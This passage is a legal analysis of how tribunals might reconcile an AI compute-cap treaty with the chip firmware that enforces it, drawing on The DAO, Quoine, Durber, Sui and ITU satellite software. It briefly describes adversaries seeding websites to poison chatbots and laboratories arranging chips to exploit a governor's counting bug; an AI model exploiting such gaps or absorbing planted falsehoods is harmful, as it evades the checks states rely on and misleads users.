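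The English text of the court's Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which might be only advice, while the French "doivent être prises" is closer to "must be taken". In its 2001 judgment the court applied the rule in Article 33 and considered the Statute's purpose, which is to let the court settle disputes through binding decisions. The court could hardly do that if one side were free to destroy the subject of the case before the judgment, so it held that its orders for such measures are binding.

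The method does not always give a predictable answer. *The Kilic and Sehil Decisions*, an article on two investment arbitrations, describes how tribunals reached contradictory conclusions about the same clause in a 1992 treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan. Nobody could find a Turkmen version of the treaty, and translations of the Russian version differed materially. A cryptographic signature would at least prevent disputes about which file the states had approved.

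### Can a tribunal reconcile words with code?

The International Court of Justice could reconcile the English and French versions of its Statute because "ought" has a range of meanings, one of which is close to the French. The governor's program produces only one result from a given input and starting state, so a treaty and its code can be reconciled only by interpreting the treaty's words to fit the code.

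A tribunal can reconcile the treaty with the code where the treaty's wording is vague. For example, if the code counts discarded synthetic data, the tribunal can read the treaty phrase "used to train a model" the same way.

Petrie and Aarne's counter can put the same work above or below the cap, depending on how a laboratory divides it among its chips. Under any ordinary reading of "used to train a model", that division doesn't affect whether the work exceeds the cap. A tribunal would therefore have to reject one of the code's two results, which would mean correcting the code rather than reconciling it with the treaty's wording.

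A plain bug is even harder to reconcile with the treaty's words, because no meaning of "operation" makes 9×10²⁵ operations equal to 15×10²⁵. The tribunal would probably treat the code as mistaken and follow the words, though Article 33 has no explicit rule for cases where no meaning fits both texts.

When a treaty's terms are vague, interpreting them in light of its purpose may also favour whichever is stricter, the treaty's words or the code. If the treaty's only stated purpose is to prevent dangerous training, a state will find it fairly easy to defend code that is stricter than the words and hard to defend code that is more lenient. A preamble that also mentioned protecting lawful research would reduce this difference.

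### Is jointly signed firmware an agreement about meaning?

States might adopt a ruleset after the treaty by cryptographically signing a firmware file. They would sign new files regularly, so it matters a great deal whether signing one counts as an agreement "regarding the interpretation" of the treaty under Article 31(3).

The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, adopted 13 conclusions on how later agreements and practice affect a treaty's meaning, and the UN General Assembly welcomed them. A subsequent agreement is a joint act in which all the parties agree on how to interpret or apply the treaty. Subsequent practice consists of separate acts that together show such an agreement. Conduct by only some of the parties carries less weight, as supplementary material under Article 32.

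A firmware signature would not be too informal to count as an agreement between the parties. The Commission requires no particular form, and an agreement need not even be legally binding for an interpreter to take it into account. But the number of signatures could be a problem, because some designs let a large fraction of the states approve a ruleset without the rest, and a file that one party refused to sign is not an agreement between all the parties.

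The states must also have taken a position on what the treaty means. According to the Commission, they have not done so if they merely set up a practical arrangement. In a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation rights, the International Court of Justice gave little weight to joint statements by the two countries' ministers, because the forms of cooperation they described were "likely to be revised in order to suit the Parties". Firmware that expires every three months seems similar. A Hong Kong court likewise did not accept that an immigration booklet, based partly on the "common view" of British and Chinese officials, was meant to interpret or apply the two countries' treaty on Hong Kong.

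The hardest condition to meet is awareness. The parties must share an understanding that they "are aware of and accept". Members of a local tribe had regularly used an island between Botswana and Namibia. The International Court of Justice held that this use could help to interpret the boundary treaty only if the authorities on one side connected it with their view of the boundary, and those on the other side were fully aware of that connection and accepted it. States that sign a file with a hidden bug have no shared understanding about the bug. The case for an agreement is much stronger if they knowingly choose to count discarded data and record that choice in the specification.

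A series of signed files might count as subsequent practice even if no single file counts as a subsequent agreement. In a trade dispute between Canadian cattle producers and the United States, a tribunal found too little evidence of a subsequent agreement but decided that the same evidence established subsequent practice. Silence can also count as acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction. A state that received clear notice of how the code treats discarded data, and ran the code for five years without complaint, would have trouble arguing that it had never accepted that treatment.

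Who did the signing also matters. The conduct of junior officials can count as state practice if it is unequivocal and their government should have known about it but did not contradict it within a reasonable time. French tax officials had not taxed the pensions of retired employees of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, but the tribunal that heard the dispute gave decisive weight to contrary statements by the French government. A signature from a ministry's engineers might therefore count for little if the foreign minister had publicly taken the opposite view. A private chip company's conduct would not be state practice unless the company was exercising a state's authority.

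Even a genuine agreement does not automatically override the treaty's words. The International Law Commission calls such agreements authoritative but "not necessarily conclusive", and presumes that the parties mean to interpret their treaty rather than amend it. Signed firmware could therefore help settle whether discarded data counts, but it would be a weak basis for lowering the cap from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Because the Commission gives more weight to agreements that are clear and specific, states that want a file to count as an interpretation could sign a short statement with it, listing the readings the code adopts.

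### Is a state in breach if its chips allow a forbidden run?

Suppose a bug in the chip code lets a laboratory train a model with 1.3×10²⁶ operations when the treaty's cap is 10²⁶, and the other states learn of it a year later. Whether the laboratory's state broke the treaty depends on who ran the laboratory and exactly what the state promised.

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as a statement of customary law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. *Treaty-Following AI* explains that a state can be responsible without being at fault, and that its intentions are in principle irrelevant.

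A government laboratory's conduct is attributable to the state, even if the laboratory exceeded its instructions. A private laboratory's conduct usually is not, unless the state directed or controlled the run or later adopted it. Even when the conduct is not attributable to the state, the state may have broken its own duty to prevent the run. If it guaranteed that no such run would happen on its territory, it is in breach. If it promised only to take reasonable care, it has probably kept its promise by installing the approved governors, inspecting laboratories and following up any warnings. "No Party shall permit" could support either reading, though "permit" suggests that the state knew about the run.

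The state might argue that it relied on software that everyone had approved. It could claim that the other states consented to the run. Consent can excuse an act, but only within the limits of what a state agreed to, and signing a file is not consent to every run that an unknown bug allows. It could also claim estoppel, which prevents a state from going back on a clear statement that another state relied on to its detriment. A signature alone shows only that a state approved the file. The argument would be much stronger if the states had also declared that laboratories could treat the governor's approval as final.

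Acquiescence, or acceptance through silence, could be a stronger defence if the other states knew what was happening. The Commission's discussion of silence cites a case in which a technical document prevailed even though it departed from a treaty's words. A 1904 treaty between France and Siam, now Thailand, placed part of their border along a watershed. French officers then drew a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, and Thailand later argued that the true watershed put it on the Thai side. Siam had received the map, asked for more copies and raised no objection for decades.

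In 1962 the International Court of Justice ruled for the line on the map. It also rejected Thailand's claim to have accepted the map by mistake, because anyone who looked at the map could see where it placed the temple. A bug in a governor would rarely be so visible. But if the governors had reported the total for every run and nobody had protested for years, the other states would be in much the same position as Thailand.

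Shared error is a weaker defence. The 2001 articles do not include mistake among the circumstances that excuse a breach. They do include force majeure, but it requires an event beyond the state's control that made performance materially impossible, and the laboratory could have kept its run under the cap. A shared mistake may still help show that the state took reasonable care. It can also reduce what the state owes, because the articles take account of an injured state's negligence if it contributed to the harm, and the other states may have reviewed and signed the same faulty code.

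None of this would help the state much with a second run after it had learned of the bug. This would also be a poor defence for a government laboratory that found the bug and arranged its chips to exploit it.

### Software that reads the treaty itself

States can replace many of the default rules with their own. *Treaty-Following AI* has the fullest discussion of how they might do so for AI, but it proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions and refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent reads the treaty and works out what it means for each action, whereas a governor applies rules that people have already interpreted and turned into code.

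The agents could use the ordinary Vienna Convention rules. The convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so it does not explicitly exclude a machine. An agent's reading would guide only its own behaviour and would not bind any state or court.

The article identifies several problems with this approach. An agent may be unable to find the negotiating records, or may have to search a huge body of other international law for relevant rules. Two states' agents could each choose a defensible reading that favors its own government. An adversary could also plant false evidence of how states apply the treaty. Pro-Russian websites have already published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the sites' false stories at least 33% of the time.

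Fixed code avoids that last problem because the governor checks jobs without referring to any documents. For the same reason, a new agreement between the states does not change those checks until the states sign an update.

The other option is to write rules of interpretation into the treaty itself. Article 31 lets the parties give terms a special meaning, so they could define expressions such as "self-replication" that have no settled meaning in law. They could also direct interpreters to rely mainly on how other states' agents have applied the treaty, so that the readings converge. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests adding a special tribunal as well, which could rule on hypothetical cases.

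A treaty with governors could easily use special meanings too. The parties could agree that "training" means whatever the specification defines as training, which would remove many disputes about vague terms. This agreement would not make a coding error lawful, because the special meaning would come from the specification rather than from the file on the chip.

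## What happened when people bound agreements to smart contracts?

No tribunal has yet had to choose between a treaty and a program, but private parties have argued about similar conflicts since at least 2016, including some that involve smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that holds assets and moves them automatically when coded conditions are met. The parties don't have to trust each other to pay, but they also can't easily stop a payment that nobody intended.

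### The DAO's terms put the code first

The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund without managers. It opened in spring 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. Investors sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens that let them vote on which projects the fund would back. According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ether, about 14% of all the ether in existence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which later investigated the sale, put the total at about 12 million. By either count, the ether was worth about $150 million.

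The fund's website explained in English how the fund worked. Under the published terms, however, those explanations were only educational, the code on the blockchain contained the whole agreement, and the code prevailed over any explanation that conflicted with it.

A member who disliked the fund's decisions could "split" from it, taking a share of the ether into a new fund with the same code. The flaw was in the order of the steps:

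1. The member asked to split, and the program looked up the member's balance.
2. The program moved the matching amount of ether into the new fund.
3. It then sent the member any reward that was due. On Ethereum the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, which runs when the payment arrives.
4. The recipient's program immediately made the same request to split.
5. The first request had not finished, so the balance had not changed, and the fund paid out again.
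6. Only after the repeated requests had ended did the program set the balance to zero.

A member with 100 ether who repeated the request 20 times would therefore move 2,000 ether. Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented this. This type of bug was already known, and five days before the attack one of the fund's creators had assured investors that the bug did not put their money at risk.

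On 17 June 2016 somebody used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million. The next day an open letter appeared, supposedly from the taker. The writer claimed to have read the code, found that it rewarded splitting with extra ether, and lawfully used that feature. The writer also called any attempt to take the ether back theft and threatened to sue. The letter's cryptographic signature was invalid, so someone else may have written it.

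The argument is stronger than it may sound, because the investors had agreed to terms under which the code overrode every description of it, the code was public, and it ran exactly as written. But hardly anyone could have joined the fund understanding that one member might withdraw the same share repeatedly. No court ever decided the question.

### The fork that reversed the loss

The taker could not withdraw the stolen ether immediately. It sat in a new fund with the same code as the old one, and that code imposed a waiting period of several weeks. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the taker's reach.

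Ethereum's developers first proposed a limited change that would freeze the ether. Shortly before it was due to take effect, researchers found a bug in it that would let attackers clog the network at almost no cost, so the developers dropped the change.

The alternative was a hard fork, a change to the network's software incompatible with the old version. The new version would move the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could withdraw what they had put in. An informal online vote weighted each person's choice by the ether they held. People holding well over four fifths of the ether counted in the vote favoured the fork, but the voters together held only a small fraction of all ether. The vote was not binding, and its result took effect because the developers then released the software and most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers chose to install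 it.

The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Investors who used the new version could recover their ether. A minority refused to install it because they held that code is law. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the taker still had the ether.

After 20 July, "the code prevails" could therefore have two results, depending on which chain a person used. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann has made a similar point about the meaning of programs in general. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces the "social layer" to this episode. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-creator, uses that term for the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. These people decided who got the money, although The DAO's terms did not mention them.

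### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. B2C2, an English trading firm, used a program to place orders there. The program calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. In case those orders ran out, its designer, Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

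On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own trading program. That program had made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which kept it supplied with orders. Without it, the list of open orders slowly emptied. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

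In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described a completed order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued, and the Singapore International Commercial Court upheld its claim for breach of contract (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019).

Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows about the mistake. A court may also set the contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened.

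The Singapore Court of Appeal split over this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), with four of the five judges looking to the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its actions could be traced to Boonen's choices. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trade would also count if he had then left the program running to take advantage of such a mistake.

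Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons. He wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought about customers with loans, and he did not know that Quoine's program had failed.

The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The customers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and they did. They wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that assumption was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

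The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have decided for Quoine. He thought it artificial to ask what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

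Mance's approach would suit a chip treaty better in one respect, because it separates obvious bugs from disputed readings. Anyone who sees a governor's logs will recognise double counting as an error, but reasonable observers may disagree about whether the governor should count discarded synthetic data. The majority's approach is more useful for spotting bad faith. A laboratory whose engineers knew that the counter missed certain work, and arranged their chips to exploit the gap, would look much worse than one that found it by accident.

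Neither approach would settle whether a state had broken a treaty, since state responsibility does not generally depend on intention. Both come from one country's contract law, and the majority's reasoning relies on the traders' choice to be bound by any contract their programs made. It is not clear that states make the same choice when they install governors to carry out a written treaty.

B2C2 won, but it did not get the bitcoin back either. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to restore it because the price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. That left B2C2 with a claim for damages.

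### A screen and a server that disagreed

In October 2020 Corrine Durber played a game called Wild Hatter on the Paddy Power gambling site. She reached a second stage and clicked a button to spin a prize wheel, which stopped at the "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71. Paddy Power paid her £20,265.14, the amount of the smaller "Daily Jackpot".

The company explained that a random number generator had picked the Daily Jackpot before she reached the wheel. The wheel was an animation that should have displayed that result. Seven weeks earlier, the firm that hosted the game had updated the animations and swapped the labels of the two jackpots. The swap had affected thirteen other players.

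Under the rules of the game, players were to spin the wheel "to determine which of the offered jackpot tiers will be won". The company relied on a clause in the site's general conditions, under which the random number generator determined the tier. The clause added that if the player's screen differed from the company's server, "our records shall be regarded as definitive".

But just above it, the company's conditions included a precedence clause. If the texts conflicted, the rules of each game prevailed over the conditions, and the conditions prevailed over the general terms.

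In the High Court's *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie first tried to read the two provisions together, because a precedence clause matters only if provisions really conflict. The company suggested that the rules merely described the entertainment, while the server determined the result. The judge could not reconcile that reading with the word "determine". He held that the provisions conflicted, so the rules prevailed and Durber had won the Monster Jackpot.

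The company's terms also excluded liability for "systems or communications errors". The judge held that this clause did not cover the mistake, because the software had done what its instructions required and the error was made by the person who wrote them. Other clauses in the same terms mentioned "human error" separately, so he inferred that its omission here was significant. A treaty clause about "malfunctions" might likewise not cover a governor with a faulty ruleset, since the governor may be carrying out every instruction it has.

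Ritchie also based his decision on two other findings: the company had not done enough to draw Durber's attention to the clauses, which were in the middle of 45 pages of small print, and the clauses were unfair under consumer law. Those findings would be little help to a state whose lawyers and engineers had taken part in negotiating a treaty.

The courts had reached the opposite result a year earlier in a case against the lottery operator Camelot, as Babayemi notes in *Game error leads to a million-pound win*. A player claimed £1 million after a display error, and the courts held that Camelot owed her £10. But the written rules in that case supported the smaller prize. They said that matching numbers would flash in a green circle, and the numbers for the £10 prize did, while a matching pair for the £1 million prize appeared without flashing.

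In both cases the court started from the words to decide which of the software's outputs mattered. A governor would also have several outputs. It might show a laboratory's staff that a run is within the cap while its signed log records a total above the cap. If the treaty does not specify which output counts, the laboratory and the inspectors could each rely on a different one in good faith.

### What would a reasonable coder think the code means?

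Durber's case depended on English sentences. When an agreement is partly in code, a court has to decide what the code means. The obvious answer is that it means whatever it does when it runs, but that would mean the code could never be wrong.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, rejected this view in its advice to the British government. The advice covered smart legal contracts, which are legally binding agreements that a program carries out at least in part. *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) describes three forms. The agreement may be in ordinary language with code that only performs it, entirely in code, or a hybrid with some obligations in words and others in code. A treaty whose ruleset only carries out its terms resembles the first form, and a treaty with source code in an annex resembles the hybrid.

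The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) proposes that courts ask what a coded term would mean to a reasonable person who understands the programming language. This "reasonable coder" would say what the code appeared to instruct the computer to do, which may differ from what the computer did. An expert would have to translate the code into English and explain to the judge why a programmer might arrange instructions in a particular way, but the judge would still decide the legal question.

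The Commission gives the example of a contract, written entirely in code, under which Bob pays Alice 10 ether a week. In the third week, an upgrade to the programming language changes how the code runs, and Alice receives only 5. If the code's meaning is whatever it does when run, Bob owed 5 and Alice has no complaint. But a reasonable coder reading the source code could say that it called for 10, so Alice could argue that Bob is in breach.

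The test works well here because the source code is right and something else went wrong. It would work equally well for a governor if a faulty compiler turned correct source code into a bad binary. It helps less when the mistake is in the source code. A coder who reads a double-counting program would correctly say that it instructs the chip to double-count. To call this a mistake, the coder has to consult something other than the instructions, such as the programmer's comments, the specification or the treaty.

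The Commission does allow this. It treats context as part of interpretation, and cites a 2021 decision of the UK Supreme Court about a tax return. A taxpayer had put a loss in the wrong box and explained this in a space for notes, which the tax authority's computer could not read. The authority argued that the return was inaccurate because the computer read only the box. The court held that a document in English does not change its meaning when a machine reads it, but expressly excluded documents in computer language from that statement. Under this principle, a treaty's wording would still mean the same thing whether or not a governor could process all of it.

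The main difficulty is machine code, the low-level instructions that the processor runs. The reasonable coder can read source code, but even an expert cannot usefully read machine code. If the parties' obligations are in machine code, the Commission accepts that the only way to find out what it means is to run it, and in that case the code means whatever it does. The Commission expects that parties will nearly always have agreed to the source code, but advises them to say so.

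The DAO shows why that advice matters. Its terms referred to the code at a particular address on the Ethereum blockchain, which stores compiled code rather than source code. Read literally, the terms meant the version that only a computer can read, which helps the taker. If they meant the published source code, a reasonable coder could argue that a function for splitting off a member's share was plainly meant to pay it once. The taker could reply that anyone could see the order of the steps in the source code.

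A chip treaty would have the same problem, because the states would sign the binary. A state could claim that it had agreed only to that file, unless the parties had also declared which source code they approved.

The Commission mostly lets the parties choose whether code or prose governs when the two conflict. According to DLA Piper (2022), a law firm, the matters the Commission lists for parties to settle in advance include whether the code defines obligations or only performs them, and which version takes precedence if a term appears in both words and code.

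The computer scientist Shaanan Cohney and the lawyer David Hoffman reach a similar position from the engineering side in *Transactional Scripts in Contract Stacks* (2020). They argue that nobody can in practice remove every bug from this kind of code, so some agreements will produce results that no party wanted. They propose that courts read a program as one layer in a "stack" that also includes the written terms and whatever the parties told each other. A court would then have to interpret even a clause that puts the code first.

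In an earlier paper, *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), Cohney, Hoffman and two other colleagues compared the promises and the code of the 50 digital-token sales that raised the most money in 2017. Many sellers had not put their promised protections for investors into the code. A significant number had also kept the power to change the code without telling the buyers. An investor who read only the sales document would not have known about either problem. Treaty parties would be much better at checking each other's code, but a legislature asked to ratify the treaty might be in roughly that investor's position.

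### Freezing funds on Sui

Blockchain operators now respond to such failures much faster than they did in 2016. On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. A check in its code failed to catch numbers that were too large, so the attacker could deposit almost nothing and receive credit for an enormous sum. Cetus put the loss at about $223 million.

Within hours, many of Sui's validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions, refused to process anything from the attacker's addresses. This froze about $162 million. The attacker had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators couldn't block transactions.

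No court had ordered the freeze, and the validators could impose it without an order. Each validator's voting power is proportional to its stake, the currency that it and its supporters have pledged. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with about two thirds of the total stake, so validators with a little over a third can block it.

Recovering the money was harder, because a transfer required the attacker's signature. The validators therefore voted on a software upgrade that would allow specified transfers out of the attacker's addresses without that signature. Votes were weighted by stake, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, stayed neutral. By 29 May, a week after the theft, validators with about 90.9% of the stake had voted in favour. The money went to a wallet under joint control. Critics objected that validators could use the same method to move anyone's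 money without the owner's signature.

In November 2025, the validators of another blockchain, Berachain, stopped the whole network while developers prepared an emergency fork. An attacker had exploited a flaw in Balancer, an exchange whose design Berachain's own exchange shared, and about $12 million of users' money was at risk. The halt also blocked transactions by people who had nothing to do with the exchange.

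The courts were far slower than any of these operators.

| Case | What happened in practice | What happened in law |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | A fork reversed the loss after 33 days | No court ruled on who owned the ether |
| Quoine | The exchange reversed the trades the next day | The final ruling on liability came after 2 years and 10 months |
| Durber | The company paid only the smaller prize | The High Court ruled after more than 4 years |
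| Sui | Validators froze most of the money within hours and approved its recovery within a week | The validators acted without a court order |

### What carries over to states and chips

States that sign rulesets would have much the same power as the people who run a blockchain. If enough of them agree that the code is wrong, they can replace it, whatever the treaty says about the code's authority. The DAO's investors had accepted a clause that favoured the code about as strongly as possible, but the clause held only until most of the network preferred a different result.

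The states would find it harder to agree, however, because the state that benefits from a bug may be one of the approvers, whose signatures are needed to change the ruleset. The person who took The DAO's funds had no veto over the fork, and the attacker on Sui could not block the upgrade. Suppose a bug lets one country's laboratories exceed the cap. If every approver has to sign the correction, that country can delay it by asking for more tests or insisting that the code is right. If a large majority is enough, the others can correct the bug without its consent, but they could also outvote a state whose reading of the treaty is sound.

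When a governor blocks too much, there may be little pressure to correct it. Thousands of investors who had lost money in The DAO kept pressing for a fork to get it back. But if a governor wrongly stops training runs in only one country, the other approvers lose nothing while they wait, and some may welcome their rival's delay.

Governed chips also differ from Ethereum in how a party can leave. People who rejected Ethereum's fork just kept running the old software. Apart from the funds the fork moved, everyone who had owned ether before it owned the same amount on both chains afterwards, so nobody had to give up one to keep the other. A state that lawfully withdrew from an AI treaty couldn't leave this way, because its chips would still reject unsigned rulesets.

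A state also cannot count on a court to settle the disagreement. Durber could sue a company that had to obey the High Court's judgment, but a state generally cannot bring another state before the International Court of Justice unless both have accepted the court's jurisdiction. A treaty that does not provide for that jurisdiction might leave the disagreement to diplomacy.

The greatest difference is what a correction can undo. Ether exists only as entries in a ledger, so when Ethereum's users adopted a ledger with different entries, the investors got their ether back. Even this works only while the operators can reach the assets, and Sui's operators could not reach the roughly $60 million that had left the network.

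A training run produces a file of model weights, which its owner can copy to ordinary drives that have no governor. If a bug allows a run above the cap, the states can correct the ruleset the next day, but the model will still exist. They can demand that the laboratory delete it, but it is very hard to prove that no copy remains. They can also forbid governed chips to run the model, if the governors can recognise it, though chips without governors could still run it.

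## How do treaties whose limits are already applied by software handle errors and disputes?

Governments already use software to apply international limits on satellite interference, greenhouse gas emissions, nuclear tests and lorry drivers' hours. In all four fields, the legal text remains binding and people can correct the software's results. The regimes differ in what happens before a correction.

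### Interference between satellites

A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day above the equator, so it seems to stand still and a dish can stay pointed at it. Other satellites, such as the thousands in low orbit that provide internet access, move across the sky and often use the same frequencies. If one passes close to the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite, its signal can drown out the one the dish is meant to receive.

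The Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), deal with this problem in Article 22. Since 2000 it has limited the equivalent power flux-density, or EPFD, of each constellation. This is the combined interference from all the constellation's satellites, adjusted for the direction in which the dish is pointing:

EPFD = sum over all satellites of S × G / G_max

Here S is the power per square metre that arrives from one satellite, G is the dish's sensitivity in that satellite's direction, and G_max is its sensitivity straight ahead. If the dish is 1,000 times less sensitive towards a satellite than it is straight ahead, only a thousandth of that satellite's power counts. Because the satellites keep moving, Article 22 ties each level of interference to a percentage of time. According to ITU's *EPFD Support Page* (2020), these limits allow a constellation to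 share frequencies without negotiating with every geostationary network.

ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, the office that examines states' satellite filings, checks the limits with software. The specification for that software is Recommendation S.1503, whose fourth revision ITU (2023) published in September 2023. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The state that files for a constellation calculates "masks", which give the greatest power its satellites could send in each direction.
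2. The Bureau's software looks for the worst case, meaning the positions of a dish and a geostationary satellite that should produce the most interference.
3. It moves the constellation forward in small steps of time and calculates the EPFD at each step.
4. It compares the resulting statistics with the limits.

The software therefore tests a state's own description of its constellation. The specification provides for checking the masks against the constellation's basic transmission data only if there is a dispute. It also assumes that the geostationary satellite stays exactly above the equator. Some drift north and south, and ITU acknowledges that these could receive more interference than the software predicts. A constellation can pass the test even if some geostationary satellites in service are less well protected than the calculation suggests.

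### Findings with and without a calculation

States adopted the limits in 2000, but the Bureau had no finished program to check them until December 2016. In the meantime, under ITU's *Resolution 85 (WRC-03)* (2003), the Bureau gave a constellation a "qualified favourable finding" or a favourable finding with a date for review if its state committed to meeting the limits. Otherwise, the Bureau gave a definitive unfavourable finding. Another state that suspected a problem could ask for more information, and the two then had to cooperate to resolve it.

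The limits were binding throughout this period. Under the Radio Regulations, a state is in violation if its constellation exceeds them without the agreement of the affected states, even if no program has calculated the excess.

When the software was ready, ITU's *Examinations under Resolution 85 (WRC-03)* (2016) announced that the Bureau would review its earlier findings. The Bureau would write to each state concerned and give it three months to send its masks and any missing data. A state would keep its original filing date if it replied in time and get a new one otherwise. These dates help determine which systems have priority.

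The Bureau uses the program's result directly in its legal finding. ITU's *Description of EPFD validation and results of examination*, which covers the American filing USASAT-NGSO-3B-R, lists the software's result in one column and the result of the Article 22 examination in another, with "Pass" beside "Favorable" in many rows. If the Bureau finds that a constellation exceeds the limits, the frequencies concerned lose their date of protection. The operator can submit new data, but the new filing gets a new date. A false "Fail" could therefore put an operator behind its competitors, although it would not switch off any satellites.

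Some satellite constellations do not fit the software's model. ITU's *Resolution 85 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023) acknowledges this and still allows them a qualified favourable finding, on stricter terms than in 2003. The state must send its commitment to meet the limits, a detailed technical description, and results from both the existing software and a simulation that models the constellation properly. It must also identify the parts of S.1503 that fail. The Bureau publishes all this and reviews the finding once better software is available.

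The equivalent in a chip treaty would be to provisionally permit a computation that the governor cannot classify, in return for a documented explanation of why the ruleset is wrong. The risk is that the provisional permission lasts for years. In 2023 the states noted that some constellations were still waiting for a review even though the software existed, and they called for urgent studies on how to keep a qualified finding from lasting indefinitely.

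The software has also fallen behind its specification, S.1503, and still uses the version engineers agreed on in 2013. ITU revised S.1503 again in 2018 and 2023, but its support page, last modified in April 2026, describes the software as an implementation of the 2013 version. ITU's *EPFD examination support* lists a new test version of a calculator, released in October 2026, which is also for the 2013 version.

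In the meantime, users need workarounds, and ITU's *EPFD Validation Software User Guide* (2021) lists several. The 2013 specification assumes that all the satellites in a constellation have orbits of the same size, shape and tilt. If a constellation has several kinds of orbit that it does not use at the same time, the guide recommends a separate run for each. If it has several kinds of ground station, the guide recommends one set of figures to represent them all. A filing form also lets states choose "other" for how their satellites avoid the geostationary arc, but the software does not support that option. Each workaround is a small decision about how to apply Article 22, and most would be hard to find in the treaty, but the Bureau has at least written them down where other states can read and challenge them.

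### Two programs and a board

The Bureau's package contains two programs for the same calculation. Two companies, Transfinite and Agenium, wrote them independently because the algorithm is complex. Transfinite says that when the companies compared the programs under ITU's supervision, the results differed by less than 0.1 decibels (about 2% in power) in most cases. The package can also plot the two sets of results on one graph.

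Such close agreement makes ordinary coding errors unlikely, but the programs can still conflict. They agree to within 0.1 decibels only in "most cases", and even a smaller difference can change the result near a limit. If one program puts a constellation 0.04 decibels below the limit and the other puts it 0.04 decibels above, the first reports a pass and the second a failure.

Neither Resolution 85 nor the 2016 circular gives one program precedence over the other. The Bureau still has to issue a finding, so its staff must choose between them. S.1503 allows any state to run the same algorithm on its own computers, partly to help resolve disputes with the Bureau. This process is much less drastic than Aarne and Petrie's device, which has two governors and locks when the governors' outputs differ. The Bureau can use a less drastic process because it is examining paperwork, often years before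 a constellation is complete, and nothing has to stop while its engineers look for the cause of a discrepancy.

Like the two governors, the two programs cannot detect a fault in the specification they share. S.1503 has such a fault, because it fails to model some constellations.

A state that disputes the Bureau's finding can ask for a review and then appeal to the Radio Regulations Board, which consists of twelve elected experts. The Board's decision is final for the Bureau, but a state that still disagrees can raise the matter at a World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments meet every three to four years to revise the Radio Regulations.

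Besides hearing complaints, the Board interprets unclear provisions of the Radio Regulations, as similar bodies do for trade and arms control treaties. It does this in advance through ITU's *Rules of Procedure* (2025), which also supply practical procedures that the treaty lacks. Both the states and the Bureau must use these rules. For example, the Board reads the treaty's term "transportable" earth stations to mean stations that operate only at fixed points, so the Bureau treats a filing without geographical coordinates as incomplete. A clerk or a program can apply that test. Other rules prescribe whole calculations, such as the one for power levels from antennas on aircraft.

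The Board replaced all its earlier rules after the 2023 conference changed the treaty. A similar board for a chip treaty could use its rules to settle whether discarded synthetic data counts, before any laboratory's training run depended on the answer.

### The Kyoto Protocol's transaction log

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of most developed countries. For a period of several years, each country received an "assigned amount" divided into units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Countries could trade these units and others that they earned through approved projects. At the end of the period, a country had to hand in enough units to cover its emissions.

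Each country kept its units in an electronic database called a national registry. A central program, the international transaction log, checked every proposal to issue, transfer, cancel or use units before the registry carried it out. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) ran the log.

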